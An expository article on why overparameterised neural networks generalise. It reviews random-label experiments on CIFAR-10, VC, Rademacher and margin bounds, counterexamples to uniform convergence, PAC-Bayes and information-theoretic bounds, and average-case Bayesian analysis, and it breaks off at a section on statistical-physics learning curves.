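# Why overparameterised models generalise: Bayesian and information-theoretic answers where worst-case learning theory fails

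## What is the generalisation puzzle?

Generalisation is a machine learning model's ability to predict correctly on data that played no part in its training. Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when learning from a sample is reliable. Its main answer since the 1970s has been that a model's performance on the sample is a good guide to its performance on new data, provided the learner chose it from a sufficiently limited set of models. Modern neural networks do not meet that condition, because they have enough adjustable numbers (parameters, or weights) to fit their training data whatever the labels are. The generalisation puzzle is why they still predict well on new data.

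### The set-up

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels and labelled with one of ten classes, such as "airplane", "dog" or "truck". A learning algorithm receives 50,000 of the photographs with their labels and returns a model, a function that assigns one of the ten classes to any image. The other 10,000 photographs are reserved for testing.

The theory assumes that all these labelled images, and any future ones, come independently from a single unknown probability distribution $\mathcal D$. That is a large assumption about the uniformity of nature, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, remark, but the puzzle does not turn on it: it arises even where the assumption holds. Given $\mathcal D$, a model $h$ has a *true error* (also called its risk), the probability that it misclassifies a fresh image:

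$$L_{\mathcal D}(h)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}[h(x)\neq y].$$

The *training error* $L_S(h)$ of a classifier $h$ is the fraction of the training set $S$ that $h$ gets wrong. The *generalisation gap* is the true error minus the training error, $L_{\mathcal D}(h)-L_S(h)$. We cannot compute the true error because the data distribution $\mathcal D$ is unknown, but the error on 10,000 test images estimates it to within about a percentage point.

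The *model class* $\mathcal H$ contains every model the algorithm could in principle return. For a neural network, it contains the function given by each setting of the weights. A model with zero training error is an *interpolating model*. A network is *overparameterised* if it has enough parameters to interpolate the training set under any labelling.

A model that interpolates its training set can still be wrong on every other photograph, because changing its answers outside the training set doesn't affect the fit. So if interpolating networks do well on new photographs, something other than the fit must favour the models that generalise. Such a preference among models that fit equally well is called *inductive bias*.

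### Training on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues made the puzzle famous with a simple experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced every label in the CIFAR-10 training set with one picked at random, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane". They then trained the same networks with the same settings as for the true labels. Because the random labels had no relation to the images, one might have expected training to stall.

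It did not. They tested small versions of two convolutional networks (Inception and AlexNet), which apply the same filters across the whole image, and two multilayer perceptrons, which are plainer networks with no built-in assumptions about images. Without the usual safeguards against overfitting, all four reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. The other results, in per cent, were as follows.

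| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

With ten classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy. The gap between training and test accuracy for the small Inception network was therefore about 14 percentage points on true labels and about 90 on random ones, with the same images, number of weights and training procedure (stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on small batches of examples). Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. All four networks in the table interpolate the true labels,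 yet their accuracy on new images ranges from 51% to 86%, so the fit to the training data is a poor guide to generalisation.

When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only a fraction of the labels, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the fraction grew. The networks evidently could learn from whatever signal remained while memorising the rest. They also fitted images made of pure noise, and training started converging sooner on these than on real photographs with random labels. The team suggests that noise images are easier to tell apart because they differ more from one another than photographs of the same category do.

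On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels, even though nobody had tuned the settings for them. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, while random guessing would give 0.1%.

Regularisation, which discourages a flexible model from fitting noise, was an obvious possible explanation. Zhang and colleagues switched three regularisers on and off: data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images), weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (setting random units of the network to zero during training). On CIFAR-10, random cropping and weight decay together raised the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. On ImageNet the effect was much larger, with accuracy rising from 59.80% with all three off to 77.84% with all three on. Even without them,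 accuracy was about 600 times that of random guessing. Regularisers also did not reliably prevent memorisation. With dropout and weight decay on, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of its random labels. On CIFAR-10, however, AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random labels.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and only $2n+d$ weights can memorise any values assigned to any $n$ points with $d$ coordinates each. The construction uses $d$ weights to project the points onto a line, each at its own position, and places one hidden unit's threshold just before each position. A unit outputs zero below its threshold and rises linearly above it, so one can set the output weights in order along the line, each fixing the value at the next point without changing the earlier ones. For CIFAR-10 as the team cropped it, $n=50{,}000$ and $d=2{,}352$, which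 makes 102,352 weights. The small Inception network, which has a different design, has about sixteen times as many.

### Could training reach only a few simple functions?

Perhaps gradient descent reaches only a small, well-behaved part of the enormous model class. In a 2021 republication, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang and colleagues call the size of that reachable part the network's "effective capacity". If the effective capacity were small, classical theory would apply to the reachable part and the puzzle would be solved.

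The random-label result rules out this reply, as Sterkenburg and colleagues explain. The classical guarantee holds for every distribution, including one in which labels are unrelated to images. Under that distribution, every model has a true error of exactly 90%. If the reachable models were few enough that 50,000 examples kept training error within 15 percentage points of true error for all of them, every reachable model would have a training error of at least 75% on random labels. The small Inception network reached 0%. The reachable set is therefore not small in the sense the theory needs, nor is it small by classical measures such as VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, which depend on how well a class can fit arbitrary labels.

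This argument is limited because it concerns the set of functions that training can reach over all possible labellings. On the true labels alone, training may well end in a much smaller region, and the experiment doesn't rule this out. But that region depends on the data, whereas the classical theorem requires a class fixed before the data arrive. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux and Marcus, 2026) reviews recent work that tries to overcome this problem by proving guarantees for the part of parameter space that the algorithm visits.

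### What "worst case" ranges over

The property at the centre of the classical theory is *uniform convergence*. In the form that Hellström, Durisi and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Bounds*, give it, a class $\mathcal H$ has this property if, for any tolerance $\epsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, a large enough sample size $n$ makes the following true:

$$\text{for every } \mathcal D:\quad \Pr_{S\sim\mathcal D^n}\big[\text{for every } h\in\mathcal H:\ |L_{\mathcal D}(h)-L_S(h)|\le\epsilon\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

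People call this a worst-case guarantee, and the phrase covers three different things.

The bound is worst-case over *data distributions*, so the same $n$ has to suffice for photographs, for random labels and for any problem an adversary might construct. It is also worst-case over *models*, because it must hold for all of $\mathcal H$ at once, including networks that training would never produce. As the essay *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?* explains, a class may contain a million functions that fit the data and predict well, but a single one that fits and predicts badly sets the bound for them all. The bound is nearly worst-case over *training samples* too, but a fraction $\delta$ of samples may violate it, because chance could deliver the same airplane 50,000 times.

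An average-case analysis drops the requirement that a guarantee hold for every data distribution. It assumes some source of problems and measures how well a learner does on a typical one. A fully Bayesian analysis, for example, puts a probability weighting on the possible data distributions and averages over them, whereas the classical approach takes the worst (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020, *Generalization bounds for deep learning*). The usefulness of the result therefore depends on how well the weighting matches the problems the learner actually faces.

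Such a weighting is a *prior* if it is fixed before anyone sees the data. One can equally put a prior $P$ on models, so that some count for more than others from the start. A *posterior* $Q$ is a weighting chosen after seeing the data. In Bayesian inference the posterior follows from the prior by a set rule: multiply each model's weight by the probability it gives to the data, then rescale so that the weights add up to one. The *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior:

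$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\left[\log_2\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}\right]\ \text{bits}.$$

Suppose the prior gives equal weight to 1,024 models and the data rule out all but 256. Each remaining model now has four times its prior weight, so the divergence is $\log_2 4=2$ bits. If the data left only one model, the divergence would be 10 bits.

PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" is for "probably approximately correct") still hold for every data distribution and nearly every sample, but they bound the average error of models drawn from the posterior instead of the error of every model. A bad model therefore does little harm if the posterior gives it little weight. The bound holds for all posteriors at once, with an allowance for the gap between training error and error on new data that grows with the posterior's divergence from the prior. According to *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020),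 the prior is an analytical device that the learning algorithm need not use, and the posterior, despite its name, can be any weighting of the models, including one that Bayes's rule would not produce.

Information-theoretic bounds relax the demands about both models and samples. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, bound the generalisation gap using the mutual information between the training set and the learned model, which is the number of bits that knowing one provides about the other. In its basic form, the bound covers only the models that one particular algorithm returns, and it holds only on average over training sets. It still allows any data distribution, although the mutual information depends on that distribution. Averaging makes the mathematics easier, but Hellström and colleagues note that in practice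 one often has a single training set, for which a high-probability bound is arguably more relevant.

### Models as codes

We can also measure simplicity in bits. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, but only the sender has the labels. Sending the labels as a plain list takes $\log_2 10\approx 3.32$ bits each, or about 166,000 bits in all. A shared model shortens the message, because a label to which the model gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. If the model gave every correct label a probability of 0.9, the whole list would take about 7,600 bits.

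But the receiver does not have the model, so the sender must transmit that too. The model's *description length* is the number of bits needed to specify it in a code fixed in advance. A network with one million weights takes 32 million bits if each weight is written out at 32 bits, about 200 times as many as the plain list. Better codes need far fewer bits, and much of the debate over compression is about how many fewer. Any prior $P$ on models gives such a code, which uses about $-\log_2 P(h)$ bits for model $h$. In the example with 1,024 equally weighted models, naming one of them takes 10 bits.

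The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs it. This definition avoids having to choose a particular compression scheme. A list of 50,000 labels that all read "airplane" has a very short program. A random list almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than lists. Fewer than one list in a thousand can have a code ten bits shorter than the plain one. No general procedure computes Kolmogorov complexity, but any compressed file gives an upper limit on it.

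Zhang and colleagues concluded that no one had yet found a precise formal measure under which such enormous networks are simple. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that Kolmogorov complexity is one, and that generalisation never needed rethinking. Part of his evidence is a Gaussian process, a much older method that puts a prior directly on functions. It fits CIFAR-10 perfectly even when some labels have been altered, and its accuracy on new images declines gradually as the share of altered labels grows, much as the networks' accuracy does. A method can therefore fit noise and still favour regular functions when they are consistent with the data. The random-label experiment is compatible with this, because it rules out a hard limit on which functions training can reach, but not a preference among those functions. Wilson's reply still needs an explanation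 of why training on photographs would lead a network to a function with a short description.

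## Why do worst-case bounds fail for neural networks?

A trained network belongs to its model class, so its generalisation gap cannot exceed the largest gap in the class. Classical theory bounds that largest gap by measuring how flexible the class is. For modern networks, these measures are so large that the bounds are *vacuous*, meaning they guarantee only what is true of any model, such as an error of at most 100%.

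### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that a class of two-way classifiers can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane have a VC dimension of three. If three points form a triangle, a line can split them in all eight ways, but no arrangement of four points allows all sixteen. In the form that Valle-Pérez and Louis give, the bound says that with probability at least $1-\delta$ over a sample of $n$ examples, every model $h$ in the class satisfies

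$$|L_{\mathcal D}(h)-L_S(h)|\ \le\ C\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal H)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

for some constant $C$. If the class can always fit the data perfectly, a version without the square root holds for models with zero training error. Up to the constant, no bound that depends only on the class and the sample size can do better.

Suppose a network has ten million weights and is trained on 50,000 images. The VC dimension of a standard network grows roughly as the number of weights times the number of layers, so ten million is a low estimate of the VC dimension. With $C=1$, and ignoring the small $\delta$ term, the bound is $\sqrt{10{,}000{,}000/50{,}000}\approx 14$, which means the gap is at most 1,400 percentage points. Lowering the bound to 10 points would take a billion images.

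Improving the constant in the bound would not help. Suppose the data are drawn uniformly from ten million points that the model class can label in every possible way. The training set covers at most 0.5% of these points, and the class contains a model that labels the training points correctly and all the others incorrectly. That model has zero training error but a true error of at least 99.5%, so no bound on true error that holds for every model in the class and every distribution can be below 99.5%.

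*Rademacher complexity* takes some account of the data. Give each training image $x_i$ a random sign $\sigma_i$, either $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let each model also answer $+1$ or $-1$. The complexity is the average, over the random signs, of the best agreement that any model in the class achieves:

$$\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal H)=\mathbb E_{\sigma}\Big[\max_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,h(x_i)\Big].$$

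With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model then satisfies

$$L_{\mathcal D}(h)\ \le\ L_S(h)+\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal H)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

For 50,000 images and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is only about 0.02, so the bound depends mainly on the complexity. This ranges from 0 for a class containing a single model to 1 for a class that can fit any labelling of the sample, in which case the bound guarantees only that the error is at most 100%. If the class fits random signs with an average error rate of $e$, its complexity is $1-2e$, so even a 1% error rate gives a complexity of 0.98. The random-label experiment therefore puts ordinary networks close to the maximum. This complexity depends on the images but not on their labels, so it is the same for true and random labels, although the networks' gaps were far larger for random ones.

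The VC bound also predicts the wrong trends. It rises as a network gets wider, whereas the error of real networks often falls. Valle-Pérez and Louis note that the bound also falls at a fixed rate as the sample grows, while the error of real networks falls at a rate that depends on the data. One reason is that the worst-case distribution can change with the sample size, so the bound follows the upper envelope of many learning curves and need not resemble any of them.

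### The problem with noisy labels

Label noise causes a more basic difficulty. Suppose annotators mislabel a random fraction $q < 1/2$ of images, both in the training set and in future data. Nobody can predict which images they will mislabel, so every model has a true error of at least $q$. An interpolating model fits even the mislabelled training images, so its training error is zero and its gap is at least $q$. No valid bound on that gap can shrink to zero as the training set grows.

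With $q=10\%$, a network with zero training error and a true error of 10.5% is close to the best possible, yet the gap between its two errors is 10.5 points. Uniform convergence bounds this gap, but for interpolating models on noisy data, the useful quantity is the distance between the true error and the best achievable error.

### Norms and margins

Counting weights ignores their size, which matters more than their number for some models. A support vector machine is a linear classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) uses it to show how explanations can overlap. The VC bound is enough to explain why the machine generalises when there are far more examples than coordinates. It fails when there are more coordinates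 than examples, but a bound based on the margin can still work because it depends on the margin's width relative to the spread of the data.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, extended this idea to deep networks. A network gives each class a score, and its margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. Let $W_k$ be the weights of layer $k$ after training and $Z_k$ its weights before training, and let $B$ be the length of the longest input. For a chosen margin $\gamma$, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on the true error is

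$$\Big(\text{fraction of training examples with margin}\le\gamma\Big)\;+\;\frac{B}{\gamma\sqrt n}\,\prod_{k}\|W_k\|_2\,\Bigg(\sum_{k}\bigg(\frac{\|W_k-Z_k\|_{2,1}}{\|W_k\|_2}\bigg)^{2/3}\Bigg)^{3/2}.$$

The spectral norm $\|W_k\|_2$ is the largest factor by which layer $k$ can stretch a vector, so the product limits how much the whole network can amplify a change in its input. The sum measures how far training has moved the layers from their starting point, using a norm that adds up the lengths of a matrix's columns. The number of weights does not appear explicitly.

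*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that dividing by the margin alone would not be valid. In a simple network, doubling the weights of one layer doubles all the scores, and therefore the margin, without changing any prediction. A bound that divided only by the margin would then shrink even though the network had not improved. Multiplying by the product of the layers' norms cancels this effect, because that product also doubles.

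Unlike the VC dimension, this bound depends on the weights that training found. It can therefore be larger for a network that memorised random labels than for one that learned the true ones. Researchers proposed many variations on it after 2017, hoping that better proofs would give smaller values.

### Bounds that grow with the data

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) checked whether such bounds at least fall as the training set grows. They trained five-layer networks, 1,024 units wide, on training sets of 128 to 32,768 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. They updated the weights after each image and stopped once the network classified 99% of its training images with a margin of at least 10.

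The test error fell as $n^{-0.43}$, but the distance between the weights and their starting point grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$, and the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to $n$. Together these quantities outgrew the $\sqrt n$ in the denominator, so the bound of Bartlett and colleagues grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$, as did a similar bound by Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues. These exponents imply that, over the whole range of sample sizes, the test error fell by a factor of about 11 while the bounds rose by a factor of more than 40. The old VC bound is very large, but it decreases with more data.

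The result depends on the training settings, since Nagarajan and Kolter found that the bounds behaved better with larger batches of images per update. They still suspected that the problem was uniform convergence itself, not these particular norms, and looked for a case where they could prove it.

### A model that generalises without uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter defined the tightest uniform convergence bound provable for a given algorithm and data distribution, in order to rule out every possible refinement. They discarded a fraction $\delta$ of the possible training sets and kept only the models that the algorithm produces from the remaining ones. The bound is the largest difference between true error and sample error for any of these models on any of the remaining training sets. Any smaller class of models would exclude some that the algorithm produces.

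They then constructed a linear classifier for which even this bound fails. Each input has a few signal coordinates and a very large number $D$ of noise coordinates, and its label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The signal part is $2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. The noise part is Gaussian, with a squared length of about 32. Training starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step, which adds up the $n$ training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The signal weights become $2nu$, because the signals all point the same way once multiplied by their labels, and the noise weights become the sum of the $n$ noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

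The classifier is right on an input if its output times the label is positive. With a thousand noise coordinates per training example, the contributions to this product are roughly as follows.

| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | random, typically about ±1 | right, almost always |
| Training example | 4 | 32 | right |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | wrong |

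The weights include each training example's noise vector, so that noise contributes its full squared length of 32 to the classifier's output on that example. Reversing the noise pushes the output towards the wrong answer instead, and the classifier gets every example wrong in a copy of its training set with the noise reversed. It still generalises almost perfectly, because a new example's noise is unrelated to the weights and nearly cancels out.

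Because Gaussian noise is symmetric, the reversed copy has exactly the same distribution as the original. If we discard a quarter of all training sets, the chance that we discard a random training set or its reversed copy is at most one half. Some training set must therefore remain along with its copy, and Nagarajan and Kolter show that we can choose one for which the classifier has a true error below $\epsilon$ but misclassifies every point in the copy. The classifier's true error and its error on the copy then differ by at least $1-\epsilon$, so even the tightest uniform convergence bound must be at least this large.

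The classifier in this argument has a low true error and a high error on the reversed sample, which is the opposite of overfitting. Uniform convergence fails here only because it is two-sided, meaning that it limits the gap between true and sample error in both directions. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem would not apply to a purely one-sided bound, but know of no easy way to make the existing tools one-sided. PAC-Bayes bounds are usually stated in one-sided form, but Nagarajan and Kolter show in an appendix that these too are nearly vacuous in their examples. Valle-Pérez and Louis reply that this result covers only standard PAC-Bayes bounds. A bound whose proof assumes zero training error from the start can be truly one-sided, and a bound can also depend on the training set in ways other than through the learned model.

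A second example uses a real network, trained to tell which of two spheres in 1,000 dimensions a point lies on, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.1. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on between about 4,000 and 65,000 points, and its test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.5}$. They then moved every training point to the nearest position on the other sphere and changed its label to match. The new dataset again has the same distribution as the original, but the network misclassified every point in it. This happened because, as plots show, the decision boundary bulges around each training point far enough to take in the nearest part of the other sphere. Around fresh points, it mostly runs between the two spheres.

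They conjecture from this that gradient descent finds functions that are simple on a large scale and intricate on a small one. The large-scale simplicity would explain the good predictions, and the small-scale detail would make uniform convergence fail. The sphere experiment supports the conjecture for one artificial task but does not establish it for photographs.

### Objections and a partial defence

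The NeurIPS reviewers of *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) were divided. One wrote that the claim in the title was not correct. Another called the linear construction "a bit of a 'straw man'" because it leaves out regularisation, which is meant to keep the weights small. This reviewer raised the score after the authors replied that networks often generalise without regularisation, but still wanted the paper to acknowledge that uniform convergence might work with regularisation. The published version says that the results do not exclude this.

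Another reviewer doubted that the counterexamples resemble real networks. Nagarajan and Kolter call it *pseudo-overfitting* when a classifier has a simple boundary but its output has large bumps around its training points. They report that deep networks do this only to a limited extent, but the reviewer thought the counterexamples did pseudo-overfit.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept the counterexamples but argue that uniform convergence can still do part of the work. Their idea is to compare the learned model $\hat h$ with a *surrogate* $Q$, a similar model that depends less on the details of the sample. If $G$ stands for the generalisation gap, the model's gap splits exactly into three parts, which one can then average over training sets:

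$$G(\hat h)\;=\;G(Q)\;+\;\big[L_S(Q)-L_S(\hat h)\big]\;+\;\big[L_{\mathcal D}(\hat h)-L_{\mathcal D}(Q)\big].$$

Uniform convergence only has to control $G(Q)$, the surrogate's own gap. The other two parts are the differences between the surrogate and the model on the training data and on new data.

They apply this to linear regression with more coordinates than examples, where the learner picks the smallest weights that fit noisy data exactly. No class that contains the learned model with probability above two thirds can have a uniform bound that settles at or below one and a half times the noise level. Yet under suitable conditions the model's error approaches the noise level, which is the best possible. Roughly, the inputs must vary strongly in few directions and weakly in very many, so that the fitted noise spreads thinly. The surrogate is the model that the same method would have learned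 from noise-free labels. The gap between its training and test error goes to zero by uniform convergence, and its training error is higher than the learned model's because it does not fit the noise.

The remaining part, the extra error that the fitted noise causes on new data, is also small, but the proof of this doesn't use uniform convergence. Negrea and colleagues take that proof from an earlier direct analysis by Peter Bartlett and others, and their final bound essentially matches the earlier one.

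Their other example shows how little information a surrogate may need to discard. The inputs are strings of bits, and an artificial classifier errs only on strings whose exact opposite is in the training set. As with the reversed noise, a dataset of opposites makes uniform convergence fail. The surrogate randomises the first $k$ bits of each training string. For strings of 1,000 bits and 50,000 examples, randomising just 30 bits bounds the expected gap at about 0.24%. Finding a surrogate was easy here because Negrea and colleagues had designed the classifier. For a deep network trained on photographs, one would first have to work out which details of the sample the surrogate can safely discard.

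### Do complexity measures at least track generalisation?

A bound can be far too large and still be informative if it rises and falls with the true gap. To test this, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. They varied the batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimisation method. For each network they computed 40 complexity measures, some from theoretical bounds and others from experimental work.

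Jiang and colleagues scored each measure by Kendall's rank correlation, which compares networks in pairs. The score is 1 if the network with the higher complexity always has the larger gap, −1 if it always has the smaller gap, and 0 if there is no relation. But a measure can score well by tracking a single setting. One that tracked only a network's depth, and guessed at random between networks of equal depth, would have scored 0.362. To correct for this, they also compared networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the results over all seven settings. The depth measure scores 0.11 on this average.

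Many norm-based measures did worse than chance. The product of spectral norms, the core of the bound by Bartlett and colleagues, had a strong negative correlation with the generalisation gap, so networks with higher measured complexity tended to generalise better. The best results came from sharpness measures, which record how much the training error rises when the weights are perturbed, and from related PAC-Bayes measures.

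Dziugaite and colleagues objected to the averaging because a theory that predicts the effect of width correctly can have a respectable average even if it always gets the effect of depth backwards. They compared 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments, also varying the size of the training set, and judged each measure by its worst performance under any kind of change. For each measure, there was at least one kind of change under which it predicted the wrong direction every time.

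This is a severe test, and the detailed results are more encouraging. Most of the measures reliably predicted the effect of more training data. Norm-based measures did best when the learning rate changed. None was consistently reliable when width or depth changed, although some PAC-Bayes measures were reliable in a large share of those cases.

Dziugaite and colleagues also use the support vector machine to warn against treating such correlations as causal. Doubling all the weights of a linear classifier doubles its norm but changes none of its predictions. At most, the norm indicates how hard the data were to separate, and it stops doing so once the weights are rescaled.

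### Can any bound be tight everywhere?

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that there is a limit to what better measures can achieve. The result covers any formula that estimates the true error from the training sample and the learned model. A bound that is tight for all algorithms and distributions would provide such an estimate. But if the model class has VC dimension $d$ and the sample contains at most $d/2$ examples, every such formula is wrong by about 1/8 or more in a large share of cases.

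The proof compares two situations with the same sample and the same learned model $h$. Suppose the class can label $d$ points in every possible way, and the sample contains half of them. In the first situation, $h$ is the true labelling because the algorithm happens to be biased towards it, so the true error is zero. In the second, the algorithm returns $h$ only because it fits the sample, and the true labels of the other points are random. The model is then wrong on about half of the unseen points, so its true error is about 1/4. The formula must return the same number in both situations, so it is off by at least 1/8 in one of them. With $d$ equal to ten million and 50,000 examples, nearly all points are unseen and this gap grows to about 25 percentage points. An upper bound that holds in the second situation must therefore be loose in the first.

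The formula might do better if it also used a full description of the learning algorithm. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that even then, an algorithm that learns certain sets of functions well cannot have an error that is easy to estimate for all distributions. Their main example uses arithmetic modulo 11, which keeps only the remainder of each result after division by 11. The hidden function is a weighted sum of $d$ numbers from 0 to 10 with unknown weights, and any two such functions disagree on 10/11 of all possible inputs.

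With $n$ examples and $n<d$, the sample does not determine the weights, so the algorithm must favour some solutions over others. Suppose it favours a family of functions with $n$ free weights. Some member of that family will fit almost any sample, so the algorithm nearly always returns a function from the family. If the hidden function belongs to the family, the returned function is usually exactly right. If not, it is wrong on 91% of inputs, and this is almost impossible to detect from the sample. Gastpar and colleagues show that every estimate of the error rate is off by at least 45 percentage points with probability above 0.4.

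How far these results apply to photographs is debatable, and Gastpar and colleagues leave readers to decide. In the first theorem the labels need not have any relation to the images, and the second relies on functions that few practical tasks resemble, although some specially designed networks can learn them. The theorems rule out a tight bound that makes no assumptions, but they do not show that any particular bound is loose for a particular network on a particular dataset. Gastpar and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who proposes a bound should name the data distributions for which it is tight, or state assumptions about the algorithm under which the trade-off does not apply.

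### When the error can be estimated

One such assumption is *stability*, which means that removing a few training examples hardly changes the model's losses. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes stability as probably the only widely used way to prove generalisation bounds besides uniform convergence, and it can work where uniform convergence fails. In *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (2025), Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues prove that sufficiently stable algorithms do have tight bounds. This is because one can train on part of the sample and test on the rest, and stability ensures that the model trained on the whole sample has nearly the same error. This certifies a model's performance but does not explain why a network trained on photographs would be stable.

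Gastpar and colleagues also prove a stronger negative result for any class with a large VC dimension $d$. There are functions such that, if an algorithm prefers them, every formula for estimating its error is off by at least 25 percentage points with a probability of at least one sixth. But the theorem applies only to samples of at most $\sqrt d/10$ examples. When $d$ is ten million, that is 316 examples, far fewer than 50,000. The paper lists sample sizes between $\sqrt d$ and $d$ as an open problem.

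Estimating a predictor's error can still be possible when it memorises training examples. Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events*, study a predictor made of a simple base classifier and a list of memorised exceptions. Its training error is always zero, so it gives no information about the error on new inputs. The predictor errs on a new input only if the base classifier is wrong there and the input is not on the list. Feldman and colleagues estimate how often this happens by counting the training examples that the base classifier gets wrong and that occur only once in the sample. If the base classifier comes from a class whose VC dimension is small compared with the sample size, the estimate is accurate for every data distribution and every labelling. The method requires separating the base classifier from the list,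 but a neural network stores what it has learned and what it has memorised in the same weights.

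## What changes if we study the average problem instead of the worst?

In an average-case analysis, we state our assumptions about the data from the start, as Gastpar and colleagues recommend. The main assumption is a probability distribution over learning problems, so we first have to decide what to average over.

### Averaging over every labelling

If we count every possible labelling equally, which seems neutral, no learner does better on average than guessing on images whose labels it hasn't seen. Suppose there are five images, each showing a cat or a dog, and a learner sees the labels of three. Four labellings of the other two are consistent with what it has seen. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right under one labelling, one right under two, and neither right under the last, so its average accuracy is 50%.

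This is a small case of the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert proved for supervised learning in 1996. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) states that every learner's accuracy on unseen inputs, averaged over all two-class problems, is exactly 50%. With $K$ classes the average is $1/K$, because the training labels carry no information about the label of an unseen input.

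The random-label experiment draws its problems from this uniform distribution, and the networks' test accuracy was about 10%. Almost all labellings are patternless, so the distribution is less neutral than it looks. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years. If all sequences of colours are equally likely, green is as probable as blue tomorrow. An average-case theory therefore has to give some labellings more weight than others to predict any learning. Whether real data fit the labellings a network is biased towards is a separate question.

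### The best predictor on average

Once we have chosen a distribution $\pi$ over problems, there is a best possible learner. Let $T$ be the true labelling, drawn from $\pi$, and let $A(S,x)$ be the label that learner $A$ gives to a new input $x$ after seeing the training set $S$. Its average error is

$$\mathbb E_{T\sim\pi}\,\Pr[A(S,x)\neq T(x)]\;=\;\mathbb E_{S,x}\big[\,1-\Pr(T(x)=A(S,x)\mid S,x)\,\big].$$

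The right-hand side is smallest if the learner always picks the label with the highest posterior probability. This is the Bayes predictor with prior $\pi$, so no learner has a lower average error. Under squared error, the best prediction is the posterior mean. The one-line proof assumes that the prior is the distribution that generates the problems. It does not guarantee the lowest error for a different prior or on any single problem.

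The Bayes predictor takes a weighted vote among models, and its predictions may not match those of any single model. What physicists call the Gibbs learner takes less computation because it draws one model at random from the posterior. If the posterior gives probability $p$ to one of two labels, the Bayes predictor errs with probability $\min(p,1-p)$ and the Gibbs learner with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most twice as large.

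In 1991 Haussler, Kearns and colleagues bounded the errors of both learners by the information they gain from the labels. The next label carries $H(p)=-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits on average, which is at least twice either learner's chance of error. If the prior gives equal weight to $2^N$ models, one of which is right, the labels carry at most $N$ bits in total. Either learner therefore makes at most $N/2$ mistakes on average, however many examples it sees.

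### Teachers, students and survivors

Statistical physicists went further and calculated whole learning curves. *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) does this for neural networks. A *teacher*, typically a network with random weights, labels random inputs, and a *student*, usually with the same architecture, learns from these examples. The number of weights $N$ and the number of examples $n$ go to infinity together, with the ratio $\alpha=n/N$ held fixed. In this limit almost every training set gives the same error, so one can calculate the error itself instead of a bound on it.

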